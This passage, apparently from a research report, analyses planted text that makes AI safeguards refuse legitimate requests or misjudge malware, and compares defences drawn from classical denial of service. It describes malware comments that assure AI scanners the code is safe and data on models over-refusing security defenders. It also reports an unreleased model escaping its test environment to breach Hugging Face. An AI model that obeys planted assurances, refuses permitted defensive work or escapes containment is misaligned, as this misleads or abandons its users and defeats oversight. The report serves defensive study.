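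Some products in the test refused to analyse a real malicious file, but it is less clear that the weapons text caused the refusals. Cohen doesn't describe running the same file without that text. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers sometimes block legitimate malware analysis, so the malware alone might have triggered them. The test also used only one file, and Cohen warns that results will change as developers adjust their safeguards.

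### Telling the scanner that the code is safe

An older way to defeat an AI scanner is to manipulate it into giving the wrong verdict. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) described a malware sample designed to override the instructions of any AI model examining it. The sample looked like an experiment, and it failed against some of the models the researchers tested.

*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), from Cisco's security research group Talos, covers this kind of malware more broadly. Talos collected 84 samples from four malware families between January 2025 and July 2026. The most effective techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs.

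Fetterman's category covers any malware with embedded instructions meant to influence automated analysis, whether by causing a refusal or a false verdict, so the 35% figure isn't a success rate for induced refusals. The earliest family, FRUITSHELL, is designed to cause a false verdict. It opens with a comment describing the program as harmless and doing simple arithmetic, when it actually gives an attacker remote control of the computer. The 35% is also the result for the best techniques, so it would overstate how well a typical one works.

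Such text spreads easily. Over 15 months, Talos found exact copies of the FRUITSHELL comment in nine other scripts by at least four authors. Because the copies are exact, they are also easy to find with an ordinary text search.

Fetterman concludes that planted text is always detectable because it has to be readable. Any program that can read the file can also read the text, but recognising it is harder if attackers keep rewriting it. They can freely reword a request about weapons, whereas Anthropic's refusal test string had to stay the same. Text written to manipulate an analyser is evidence that the file is malicious, and Cohen recommends treating it as such whatever the model's verdict. Adding it to evade an AI may therefore make the file easier for other tools to detect.

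### Cloudflare's measurements

In March 2026 the internet company Cloudflare found scripts on its network that contained thousands of lines assuring AI reviewers that the code was safe. Cloudflare (2026) then added similar comments to 100 scripts it knew to be malicious or abusive and asked seven models to classify them, making 18,400 calls. The experiment tested false assurances, not text designed to cause refusals.

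Without the comments, the models detected 67.3% of the scripts. Detection fell to 53.3% when comments made up less than 1% of the file, and rose to about 99% when they made up more than half. Cloudflare concluded that a few assurances can mislead a model, but a large number make the attack easier to detect.

File size probably explains much of that pattern. The same comment makes up a smaller share of a larger file, and the models missed most of the large files even without comments. The table shows detection rates by file size. The last row gives the average of Cloudflare's figures, weighted by the number of scripts in each group.

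| File size | Scripts | No comments | 1 comment | 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100 to 500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB to 1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1 to 3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |
| All sizes | 100 | 66.8% | 65.1% | 66.9% |

Among scripts of similar size, adding comments changed the detection rate by at most about 7 percentage points, and the overall rate hardly changed. Results for individual models varied more. With 20 comments, one model's detection rate fell from 90% to 67%, while another's rose from 65% to 75%.

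Cloudflare concluded that hiding malicious code in a large file works better than making claims about the code. The JavaScript file that Raj examined was about 5.4 MB, while the models in Cloudflare's test could accept at most 2.8 MB. A scanner with the same limit would receive the weapons text at the top but not the whole program, so size alone might have concealed part of the malware. The comparison isn't exact, because Cloudflare's large scripts buried malicious code among ordinary library code, whereas encoded malware looks suspicious even when only part of it is visible.

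In the experiment, some of the most advanced models returned refusals or garbled text instead of a verdict when the code had 1,000 or more comments. Cloudflare excluded malformed replies when it calculated detection rates by share of comments, so a scanner that counts a missing verdict as clean would detect less malware than those rates suggest.

Cloudflare recommends removing comments before the model reads the code. This would have removed the weapons text from the June packages and from the UAC-0099 script. However, a commenter on Schneier's post pointed out that attackers can also put text in variable names or in code that never runs.

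### Refusals nobody planted, and the cost of delay

AI models also refuse requests from scanners and analysts when no attacker has tried to provoke a refusal. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* recounts a case from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, and the model refused. The company switched to GLM-5.2, whose parameters anyone can download, but the switch delayed its response to the breach.

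This delay is a problem even when the software never mistakes a refusal for a clean result. In *Sorry, I can't help with that*, also written for Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that passing a refused case to a person takes time, during which an attacker may complete the attack. ESET raises the related possibility that attackers could steer AI agents towards actions that need human approval and use the waiting time.

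Cisco Talos advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse and to send refused requests automatically to a second model that they control. This reduces the wait for a person to step in, but the second model may interpret the same request differently, and the team has to maintain both. Bianco wants security teams to set their own safeguards and, with authorisation, to be able to lift them temporarily.

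Security vendors have a commercial interest in giving advice like this and in presenting AI scanners as one of several layers a customer needs. Their findings may still be right, and some make the threat look smaller, such as Socket's remark about conventional detection. The reports from Endor Labs, JFrog and ESET don't identify any organisation that let malware in because its AI scanner refused to analyse it. Such a case could be hard to find afterwards, because a scanner that records refusals as clean results keeps no separate record of them.

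## Where does the comparison fail because the blocked resource is a judgement?

A flood denies service by using up something that legitimate users need, such as bandwidth or memory. Attacks that keep a safeguard reasoning for minutes work the same way, because they use up computation. An induced false positive instead denies service by changing a decision. This makes it less like a flood, and the differences affect which remedies can work.

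### More capacity restores nothing

Suppose a server can answer 1,000 requests a second and legitimate users send 800. If an attacker sends another 1,200 and the server chooses at random which to answer, half of the legitimate requests fail. A second server of the same size solves the problem. Suppose instead that trigger text makes a safeguard block 400 of the 800 requests. A second machine running the same safeguard would block the same 400.

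Blocking one request doesn't use up a safeguard's ability to pass others, so adding capacity doesn't help. The attack also affects only requests that contain the trigger text. An operator who sends a test question during a traffic flood will probably see it fail or slow down, but during a false-positive attack, a test question without the trigger text gets a normal answer.

Classical denial of service does not always depend on exhausting capacity. In *Inferring Internet Denial-of-Service Activity*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues distinguish resource attacks, which overwhelm a victim with spurious requests, from logic attacks, which exploit software flaws to crash a server or slow it badly. Extra machines with the same flaw would crash too, so the usual remedy is to repair the software or filter out the offending packets. The semantic attacks that Mirkovic and Reiher describe also exploit a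 particular feature or bug, but they do so to use up resources. Induced false positives require no shortage of capacity, which distinguishes them from floods but not from denial of service in general.

Repairing a safeguard is harder than repairing a server. Fixing a server that crashes on malformed packets removes nothing that anyone needs. But a classifier's reaction to words about weapons is partly useful, and a developer who weakens it may let through real requests for help with weapons.

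Moore and colleagues explain that floods are hard to stop because there is typically no simple way to tell good requests from bad ones. A server with enough capacity can answer every request without telling them apart, but a safeguard can't, because its purpose is to refuse some.

### Copies share the mistake

Operators run several copies of a server so that one can take over when another fails. If each of three copies is down 1% of the time and the failures are independent, all three are down at once one millionth of the time (0.01³). Three copies of a classifier give no such protection against a wrong verdict, because they apply the same parameters to the same text. If one copy wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, the other two will wrongly block roughly the same requests.

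A developer could instead use two different classifiers and block a request only when both classify it as harmful. Zhang and colleagues' transfer tests, which used trigger texts made on Llama Guard 3, suggest that a service pairing that model with Llama Guard 2 could still have blocked about two-thirds of its harmless requests, while one pairing it with GPT-4o would have blocked fewer than one in a hundred. But either pair would let through any harmful request that one model missed, and an attacker with access to both models could search for a trigger text that works on both.

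The benefit depends on how often different models make the same mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with the formal account of "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers use the same scoring rule. Even if that rule looks best to each of them, they make the same mistakes, and society can end up worse off than with noisier but independent evaluators.

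Models from different companies can come close to this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers had since become known. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 means the errors rise and fall together perfectly. The figure can't be applied to safeguard classifiers, because forecasting is a different task and some answers had probably leaked into the training data. Still, it makes independent errors a poor default assumption. The planted documents that blocked questions across nine models are further evidence against independence, and their designers proposed alignment homogeneity to explain the result.

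Agreement alone doesn't prove that models share a bias. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that the usual baseline ignores how hard the questions are. If two models are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and err independently, they should agree on a share

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

of yes-or-no questions. For two models that are each right 90% of the time, that is 82%. Now suppose that 80% of the questions are easy, so both models always get them right, and that on the rest each model guesses at random. Each is still right 90% of the time, but they agree on 90% of the questions without influencing each other at all.

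If a backup classifier makes the same mistake as the first, the user is still blocked, whatever the reason. The reason matters to a developer, because training the models on different data might reduce a shared bias but would do little about a trigger text that is hard for any classifier to judge.

### Restoring access costs protection

When an operator absorbs a flood of traffic, legitimate users regain service and nobody gains a new way to do harm. But the simplest way to restore access to a safeguarded model is to raise the classifier's blocking threshold, which also lets more harmful requests through.

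An invented example shows the size of the problem. Suppose that a classifier's scores for harmless requests follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0, and that scores for harmful requests follow one with mean 4. Both have a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier blocks anything that scores at least 2.5. An attacker's trigger text adds 2 to the score of each harmless request that contains it. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, T the threshold and a the amount the trigger adds, then

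share of harmless requests blocked = 1 − Φ(T − a)

share of harmful requests blocked = 1 − Φ(T − 4).

The developer can cancel the trigger's effect by raising the threshold by the same 2 points.

| Threshold | Harmless, no trigger | Harmless, with trigger | Harmful, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 30.9% | 93.3% |
| 4.5 | 0.0003% | 0.6% | 30.9% |

The repair works for the users under attack, but it makes the safeguard miss more than two-thirds of harmful requests. On the imaginary service from earlier, which receives 10,000 harmful requests a day, the number that get through would rise from about 670 to about 6,900.

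A developer probably wouldn't accept this. Suppose the trigger is in 1% of the service's harmless requests. Raising the threshold to 4.5 would prevent about 92,000 false blocks a day but let through about 6,200 more harmful requests, so it is worthwhile only if answering a harmful request is less than 15 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. But a developer who thought 2.5 was the best threshold before the attack must consider answering a harmful request about 135 times as bad. (A harmful request is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as a harmless one to score 2.5, but harmless requests outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1, and 999 / 7.4 is 135.) With those values, the best response to the attack is to raise the threshold only to about 2.55, which would still block 29% of requests that contain the trigger.

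The example assumes that both curves have the same shape, that the trigger always adds the same amount, that harmful requests don't contain it, and that one threshold applies to everyone. Real triggers work less well on long requests, and real scores may not follow a bell curve, so the percentages are only illustrative. Once the threshold is 4.5, the attacker can bring false blocks back to 30.9% by using a trigger that adds 4 points.

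A better classifier would avoid the choice. If harmful requests had a mean score of 6 instead of 4, a threshold of 4.5 would block 93.3% of them and only 0.6% of the harmless requests with the trigger. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows that such progress is possible. Anthropic's earlier classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic, while the new system flagged 0.05% and was harder to jailbreak.

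Part of the improvement came from judging the model's answer together with the request. In one comparison, testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the older design and 2 in 226,000 attempts on a newer classifier that reads both. But the testers were trying to get harmful answers, not to block harmless ones, so the study doesn't show how the newer classifier would handle trigger text.

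The system's design could still help against some trigger texts. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which makes the final decision. Text that triggers only the small classifier uses extra computation, but the user still gets an answer. In an intermediate version, the small classifier needed a third as much computation as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If an attacker got it to pass on everything, total computation would rise by a factor of (1/3 + 1) / (1/3 + 0.1), or about three, which the developer could handle with extra servers.

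How much protection is lost by restoring access also depends on how strict the safeguard was. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that checks an AI agent's actions. In tests, its strictest setting stopped every attack but also blocked 36% of harmless actions, while the default setting stopped 98.9% of attacks and blocked no harmless actions.

Sometimes blocking a request protects little because the same help is available elsewhere. Amazon researchers found the bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension in June, and Anthropic later confirmed that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. The new classifier therefore made ordinary coding harder to block something that other models would do anyway.

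### Who decides what counts as a mistake?

Researchers can detect a flood without deciding whose requests deserve an answer. Moore and colleagues did it from outside the networks under attack. Many attackers put random false return addresses on their packets, so the victim's replies scatter across the internet. If an attacker sends m packets, someone who watches n of the 2³² possible addresses can expect about

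nm / 2³²

replies. A monitor that covers one address in 256 would see about 3,900 replies to an attack of a million packets. In recordings from 2001 to 2004, the researchers counted over 68,000 attacks. The method misses attacks that don't use random addresses, but it requires no opinion about the victim's policies.

Nobody could count false positives this way, because calling a block a mistake means judging it against some policy. Anthropic has published the categories behind Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers. "Dual use" means that the work can serve both attackers and defenders.

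| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing or debugging malware | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-in tests), writing exploits | Block it until better controls can limit access to trusted people |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
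| Benign | Debugging, incident response, reverse engineering of malware | Allow it, though the safety margin catches some |

Anthropic writes that context separates legitimate high-risk work from harmful work, meaning who is doing it and with what authorisation. A tester with a signed contract and a criminal can send identical requests. If the classifier blocks the tester, Anthropic can count the block as correct, even though the tester has lost help with lawful work.

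The right verdict on the same request can also change over time. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models couldn't easily find. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. By the same reasoning, a correct block can become a mistake when a competitor releases a better model, whereas a competitor's release doesn't affect whether a server is overloaded.

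Some defenders reject the rules themselves. In its August 2026 article, Cisco Talos calls the time lost to refusals a "safety penalty". It considers guardrails a bug when they hinder a security team, since attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse, and it wants each organisation to have the final say over what its AI may do. By that standard, almost any refusal of an authorised defender is a mistake.

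Hugging Face took a narrower view after hosted models refused to help investigate its July break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that analysing more than 17,000 recorded events required sending real attack commands to the models, whose guardrails couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The company added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models that refused as Claude Opus and Fable. Anthropic's benign list includes incident response and log analysis, so Fable's refusal was a mistake even by Anthropic's standard.

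Other complaints involve both mistaken blocks and ones that Anthropic intends. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes how Claude Code found a flaw in their own product that needed a one-line fix, and the safeguards then stopped the work. Fixing a simple flaw is on the benign list, but the engineer also wanted to test whether published attack code could be adapted for use against the product. That is close to writing an exploit, which Anthropic intends to block for unverified users.

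Anthropic argues for caution because wrongly allowing a request can do far more harm than wrongly blocking one. It deliberately launched Fable 5 with classifiers that blocked almost all biology questions, because misuse could be catastrophic and people who want to do harm can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. The task alone is often not enough to distinguish the two. Making a live vaccine, for example, involves growing the pathogen it protects against. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

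Attackers' access to unrestricted models weakens this case only where those models are good enough. Cisco Talos believes that open models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. But in biology, Anthropic found in its assessments that Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities they couldn't get elsewhere.

Changing which inputs count as benign can more than double a measured false-positive rate. *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) tested detectors of attacks on web applications and separated plainly benign inputs from harmless ones that look like attacks. In one set of results, the detector flagged 15 of the 75 plainly benign inputs, for a reported false-positive rate of 20%. It also flagged 45 of the 57 attack-like ones. Counting all the harmless inputs as benign raises the rate to 60 of 132, or 45%.

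Labels are disputed in classical network defence too. In *Peek Inside the Closed World* (2019), detectors of attack traffic at first seemed to produce 2,556 false positives. When the researchers checked these against the operator's own rules, such as which ports it allows, 2,446 were correct detections and 28 were likely to be real mistakes. So what counts as an error on a network also depends on the operator's policy. But the operator's rules could settle nearly every case, whereas security teams and AI developers disagree about the rules themselves.

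Many experiments on induced false positives use requests such as mathematics problems, which nobody thinks a safeguard should refuse. The term "false positive" is clear enough for those attacks. It becomes disputable when the victims work in security or biology, where ordinary false positives are also most common.

### Defensive refusal bias

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse people defending computer systems. It analysed 2,390 exchanges from a student competition in which teams protect live systems from professional attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

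| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| With a word such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without such a word | 11.2% |
| With a statement that the user has authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without such a statement | 11.6% |
| With both an attack word and a statement of authorisation | 50.0% |

The models refused system hardening (making a system harder to attack) most often, at 43.8%, followed by malware analysis at 34.3%. They never refused log analysis.

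Telling the model that the work was authorised seems to have made a refusal more likely. To check whether requests that mention authorisation were simply riskier than the rest, Campbell and colleagues reworded the refused ones without the statement, and the refusal rate for those tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. They suggest that models have learned to distrust such statements because jailbreaks often contain false ones. The distrust is reasonable in itself, since anyone can claim to be a defender.

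The effect of single words is less certain. The overall rates imply that only about 5% of the requests contained an attack word, so the 30.5% is based on roughly 120 requests. The researchers also trained programs to predict which requests the models would refuse. A program given only information about attack words and statements of authorisation did little better than chance, while one given a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning did well. The models seem to refuse requests whose overall meaning is close to something harmful, so defenders can't avoid refusals by changing a word or two.

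Campbell and colleagues call this a "safety-induced denial-of-service", and Promptfoo's *Defensive Refusal Bias*, an entry in a catalogue of AI weaknesses, lists it as a vulnerability. Both treat every refusal as an error because the competition was authorised, which is debatable for some requests. One refused request in Promptfoo's entry asks for a program that trains competitors by scanning every web application on a network and trying default passwords every five seconds. Anthropic's current rules for Fable 5 put password attacks in the high-risk category, so Anthropic would now intend to block this request. The refusal count also includes vague answers and advice to consult a professional. All three models date from 2024.

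No attacker caused these refusals, so they are at most ordinary false positives. They are relevant to induced false positives because they show how close many legitimate security requests already are to being blocked. Trigger text would need to raise the classifier's score less to block such a request than to block a mathematics problem.

### When the planted text really is prohibited

A safeguard isn't clearly making an error when it stops a model from inspecting malware that contains an open request for help with a nuclear weapon. This case is harder to judge than one where the trigger text is disguised.

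If the classifier's task is to judge the text, it is correct to flag a file that contains a forbidden request. Exempting everything inside a file would also make jailbreaks easy.

If the task is to judge whether answering would do harm, the block is an error, even if the classifier is right about the text. A good answer would report that the file is malware without helping anyone build a weapon. Anthropic describes the ultimate goal of its cybersecurity classifiers as preventing the model from engaging in dangerous behaviour, and the refusal does nothing to further that goal.

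The second standard is better for availability, because a scanner's customers pay for verdicts on files, not for a list of forbidden passages. It also fits Gligor's definition of denial of service. The choice of standard affects what developers notice, since a developer who tests the classifier only on labelled texts would score this block as correct and miss the problem.

Whether the refusal prevented harm depends on what the model would have done without it. The refusal was useful if the model would have obeyed the planted weapons request, but it prevented nothing if the model would have ignored the request and analysed the file. A classifier that checks the answer as the model writes it, like the one Cunningham and colleagues built, could in principle distinguish these cases. But theirs checks the prompt on its own first, so a planted request might cause a block before there is any answer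 to check.

### Can reasons correct the verdict?

A developer can correct a safeguard's judgement for good reasons, but explaining that a flooded link's users are legitimate doesn't restore the link. Anthropic asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on new biology rules before its August retraining, which sharply reduced biology fallbacks through better rules and training rather than additional servers. Cybersecurity safeguards also improved, and some users could see roughly 60% fewer interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

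Such corrections take weeks. To correct a single verdict, a user has to supply context during the conversation, and the competition data suggest that an unsupported claim can backfire. Attackers can also supply false context, as they did when they planted fake court orders in search collections.

*Parallax*, by contrast, gives its final evaluator no access to the conversation, the task or the agent's state. Text planted in those places can't mislead the evaluator, but the evaluator also can't tell whether an ambiguous action is legitimate. All three attacks that succeeded under the default setting involved ambiguous actions of this kind. More context therefore helps a safeguard only if an attacker can't plant text in it.

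Verification is one way to get context that is hard to fake. Anthropic asks security professionals who want fewer blocks to identify themselves and describe their work and security controls. The engineer at ./techtipsy objected to handing over an identity document and waiting several business days, and approval that slow would come too late to help during a break-in. A planted sentence that states malicious intent might still get an approved user blocked, because Anthropic prohibits requests with such stated intent for everyone. Two of the three access levels also limit the number of approved users, to 75 and 25, so permission can be scarce even though there is no shortage of verdicts.

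Reviewers' time is a capacity in the classical denial-of-service sense. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. In the previous six months, it received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. These figures don't measure false positives, because Anthropic also bans accounts for other reasons, such as where they were created.

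Appeals can create a lot of work. If each one took ten minutes, 398,000 appeals in six months would require about 366 hours of work a day, or 46 people working eight-hour days.

Hiring more reviewers would shorten the queue, but it would correct only mistakes in applying the policy. A reviewer can establish that a stranger wrote the weapons text in a file and clear the user who opened it. If the policy is to block penetration testing by people Anthropic hasn't verified, however, the added reviewers should uphold that block.

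## Which denial-of-service defences work for safeguards?

Most defences against flooding attacks act on whoever sends the unwanted traffic. When an attacker plants text that triggers a safeguard, the victims send the requests that get blocked, so limiting or charging the sender penalises the victims. Defences transfer better to safeguards if they deal with the planted text itself or reduce the harm from a wrong verdict.

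### Filters, limits, copies and payments

A network filter drops traffic that matches a description of the attack. According to Mirkovic and Reiher, pattern detection recognises known attacks reliably but misses slight variations, while anomaly detection catches new attacks but also flags some normal traffic. Pattern detection was enough to catch Anthropic's old refusal string, but catching reworded requests about weapons requires something closer to anomaly detection. Either way, the filter has to drop only the flagged document or passage, because blocking the whole request would deny service to the user, as the attacker intended.

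A rate limit lets some suspicious traffic through, which suits a detector with many false positives. For an AI service, a limit on each account slows attackers who have to query the service while developing a text. The jamming attack, for example, involved thousands of queries. A limit doesn't help once the text is in place, because each victim sends a normal number of requests.

Limiting the number of refused requests each document can appear in might help more. Suppose a search system withdraws a document after it has appeared in 20 refused requests, and restores it only after someone reviews it. The planted document that blocked 600 requests a day in the earlier example would then block about 20 in total before it was withdrawn. But an attacker could also get a competitor's page withdrawn by asking 20 forbidden questions about it. To prevent this, the system would have to avoid counting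 refusals caused by the user's own question.

Replication, which means running more copies, helps when an attack stalls the safeguard. It does nothing about a wrong verdict, which every copy repeats.

Making clients pay is an old idea for email. In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that a sender's computer should have to do a moderately hard calculation for each message, which costs little for one message and a lot for a million. Client puzzles apply this to servers. The server sets a problem that is hard to solve but easy to check, and does no expensive work until the client has solved it. If the client has to guess k bits, it needs on average about

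2^(k−1) attempts,

while the server needs a single check. At a million attempts per second, a 20-bit puzzle takes about half a second. An ordinary visitor would barely notice, but an attacker sending 1,000 requests per second would need more than 500 such computers.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, describes charges for some refusals. These work in a similar way against jailbreakers, who pay because they send their own requests. When an attacker plants a document that causes refusals, the victims pay instead. A charge for adding documents to a shared collection would fall on the attacker, but it would also discourage honest contributors.

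### Judging documents apart from the request

Suppose a safeguard g judges a question u together with the retrieved documents d₁ to dₖ, and blocks the request if

g(u + d₁ + … + dₖ) = 1.

If a safeguard judges the user's request and the documents together, any one document can cause a refusal. If it judges each part separately, the system can refuse only when it flags the request (g(u) = 1) and leave out any document it flags (g(dᵢ) = 1). When an attacker plants a document that gets flagged, the user then loses one source instead of the whole answer.

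Microsoft offers something close to this in Prompt Shields, which looks for attempts to manipulate a model. It checks the user's prompt and documents separately, and developers can set each check to block content or only annotate it. The document check returns a verdict for each document, so an application can drop a flagged document and answer from the rest. Microsoft's list of document attacks has an "Availability" category, which includes commands that make the model unusable or block one of its capabilities.

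However, the document check looks for hidden instructions, and a planted document can cause a refusal without them. TabooRAG's documents described invented dangers and contained no hidden instructions, and most of them still worked when Meta's similar filter screened new documents. Separate judgement also can't stop the main model from refusing after it reads a document that passed the check.

Another Microsoft tool, called spotlighting, is meant to influence the main model directly. It converts documents to base-64, a text encoding, to signal that the model should trust them less. The encoding makes documents about a third longer, so large ones may no longer fit in the model's input. Spotlighting might stop a model from obeying a planted instruction to refuse, but a believable warning in the document could still persuade it to refuse.

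AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* describes a different approach, in which developers tag the parts of a prompt that Amazon's safeguard should check. Most of the safeguard's filters skip the rest. AWS suggests tagging only the user's latest message when earlier turns have already been checked. In the earlier example of a 40-turn conversation, text that triggers the safeguard at turn 3 would then block one turn instead of 38. AWS also recommends using a new random tag for each request, so that a malicious user can't close the tag early and add unchecked text after it.

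These designs give up some protection. A user could ask the model to carry out the steps in an attached file, when neither the question nor the file looks harmful alone:

g(u) = 0 and g(d) = 0, but g(u + d) = 1.

AWS's version is riskier because the safeguard never checks the untagged text. AWS recommends leaving search results untagged only when they come from trusted sources, which rules out the open web, where checking documents separately would be most useful. An output check could catch some of the harmful combinations. Separating k documents and a question also requires k + 1 checks, though the system can run them at the same time to avoid a longer wait.

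### Removing the passage and retrying

Dropping a whole document also discards any useful content in it. If the attacker's text is a comment under a useful article, the system would serve the user better by removing only the comment.

In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested a "sanitizer", a language model that rewrites everything an agent's tools return to remove suspected instructions before the agent reads it. They used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. The table compares the sanitizer with two other defences.

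| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacker's goal achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 50% | 58% |
| Injection detector | 41% | 21% | 8% |
| Repeating the user's request | 86% | 67% | 28% |
| Sanitizer | 74% | 69% | 0% |

The detector prevented most hijackings, but the agent completed fewer tasks under attack with it than with no defence, so it would have helped an attacker who only wanted to deny service. The sanitizer kept most of the service running, but it reduced task completion by 9 percentage points when there was no attack.

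The sanitizer did less well on another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, where the agent completed 63% of tasks under attack with it and 69% without it. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also consider the attacks in these benchmarks weak, so the 0% is probably optimistic.

Sanitizers sometimes remove text that the user needs. *PISanitizer* (2025) reports that sanitizing raised task completion on AgentDojo from 40% to 67% under attack but lowered it from 82% to 71% when there was no attack. In 11 of the 13 affected cases, the tool removed a harmless instruction that the task depended on, and it can't distinguish harmless instructions from malicious ones.

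Fixed rules are faster because they don't require another model. *SPILLWAY* (2026) replaces suspicious text, such as forged conversation turns and claims that a payee's bank account has changed, with a placeholder. When text addresses the agent directly, SPILLWAY removes everything from that point to the end of what the tool returned. An attacker could therefore presumably get a whole page removed by planting such text at the top, while text planted at the bottom removes little.

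All three tools were built to stop hijacking, not induced refusals. A fake court order or a string of odd words may not look like an instruction, so an application might have to wait for a refusal and then work out which passage caused it. It could do this by halving, much as researchers found antivirus signatures. With n passages and one trigger, it needs about

log₂ n

test requests, or six for 64 passages. At three seconds each, the user waits an extra 18 seconds. Several planted passages would take longer to find, and refused tests may cost money and count towards the account's rate limit.

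Halving would also help jailbreakers find which words to change. The provider can search better because it can see the safeguard's scores, and it could remove only passages from outside sources. This weakens protection less than exempting documents from the check, since the removed text never reaches the model and the safeguard still checks what remains.

### Keeping one user's flags from affecting another

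Networks can limit each user's share of a resource according to that user's privileges and behaviour, so that one person can't use up everyone's. The equivalent for a safeguard is to count flags against individual users. Suppose a company sends the requests of 50,000 customers to an AI provider through one account. If flags count only against the account, a customer who repeatedly asks for help with weapons could get it suspended and cut off the other 49,999, even if every flag is correct.

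OpenAI lets developers attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a code identifying one end user. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends these identifiers for products with individual users but doesn't require them. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a service that passes them to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. When OpenAI acts on suspicious cybersecurity activity, it can use the identifier to temporarily suspend one user, after human review and warnings, instead of the whole organisation.

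Isolation can make things worse for the flagged user. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that after a high-confidence violation, the company blocks the identifier from all future GPT-5 requests and "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". If planted text could trigger such a block, it could permanently lock out an innocent customer. A temporary suspension with human review is safer. Users whose harmless requests OpenAI repeatedly blocks can contact support, but they have to supply details such as the exact message and the time.

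The protection also depends on the developer. OpenAI asks developers to keep blocked users from opening new accounts, and warns that repeated violations can still lead to the whole organisation losing access. Without these measures, someone could evade a block by using a series of new identifiers.

Developers can also isolate documents. If a system retrieves a customer's uploads only for that customer, a planted file can't block anyone else's requests. This doesn't help with a company wiki or a web search, where people want to read what others have written.

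### Falling back to a weaker model

An overloaded website might switch off its search page and keep serving simpler pages. Similarly, an AI service can send flagged requests to a weaker model. Because that model can do less harm, the developer can give it looser safeguards, so a user whose request is wrongly flagged gets a somewhat worse answer instead of no answer.

Anthropic's API can retry a refused request on another model within a single call. By default, it uses the model Anthropic recommends for the policy category that led to the refusal. Developers can instead list up to three models to try in order.

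The main loss of protection is that the weaker model also answers some harmful requests. It has its own safeguards, which may block a request again. The user also waits longer, because the weaker model can't start its response until the first model's attempt has failed.

After a fallback, Anthropic sends later requests in the conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour. This avoids refusals that would probably recur, but it means that one planted passage can lower the quality of an hour's work. Anthropic ties the record of the fallback to the conversation's content, so the user's other conversations normally stay on the stronger model.

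An attacker can still cause complete refusals in several ways. One is to exhaust the fallback model's rate limit, since Anthropic returns the original refusal when that model is unavailable. Suppose an application normally has 5 flagged requests a minute and can send 20 a minute to the fallback model. If planted text raises flagged requests to 60 a minute, 40 of them get refusals. Extra capacity, in the form of a higher rate limit, solves this part of the problem.

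The attacker might also choose a category with no fallback. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, Opus 5.5, like Opus 5, blocks outright any attempt to extract its internal reasoning. Anthropic's developer guide warns that the triggering wording can be in a tool description or a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), not just in what the user typed. Nobody appears to have tested whether text planted in a document would reliably trigger the block too.

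Finally, developers can forget to turn on fallback in some places. The setting doesn't carry over to other agents that a tool calls, and Anthropic's automatic version doesn't work for batch jobs. Anthropic advises developers to count refusals and successful fallbacks separately and to set an alert for the gap between them.

The table compares the defences. A defence "carries over" if it restores some service during an attack through false positives, even if it does not stop every such attack.

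| Classical defence | Safeguard version | Does it carry over? | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Block every request that contains suspicious text | No | Completes the attack |
| Filtering | Judge documents separately and leave out flagged ones | Yes | Misses harm that appears only in combination |
| Filtering | Remove the passage and retry | Yes | Loses some useful text and can add delay |
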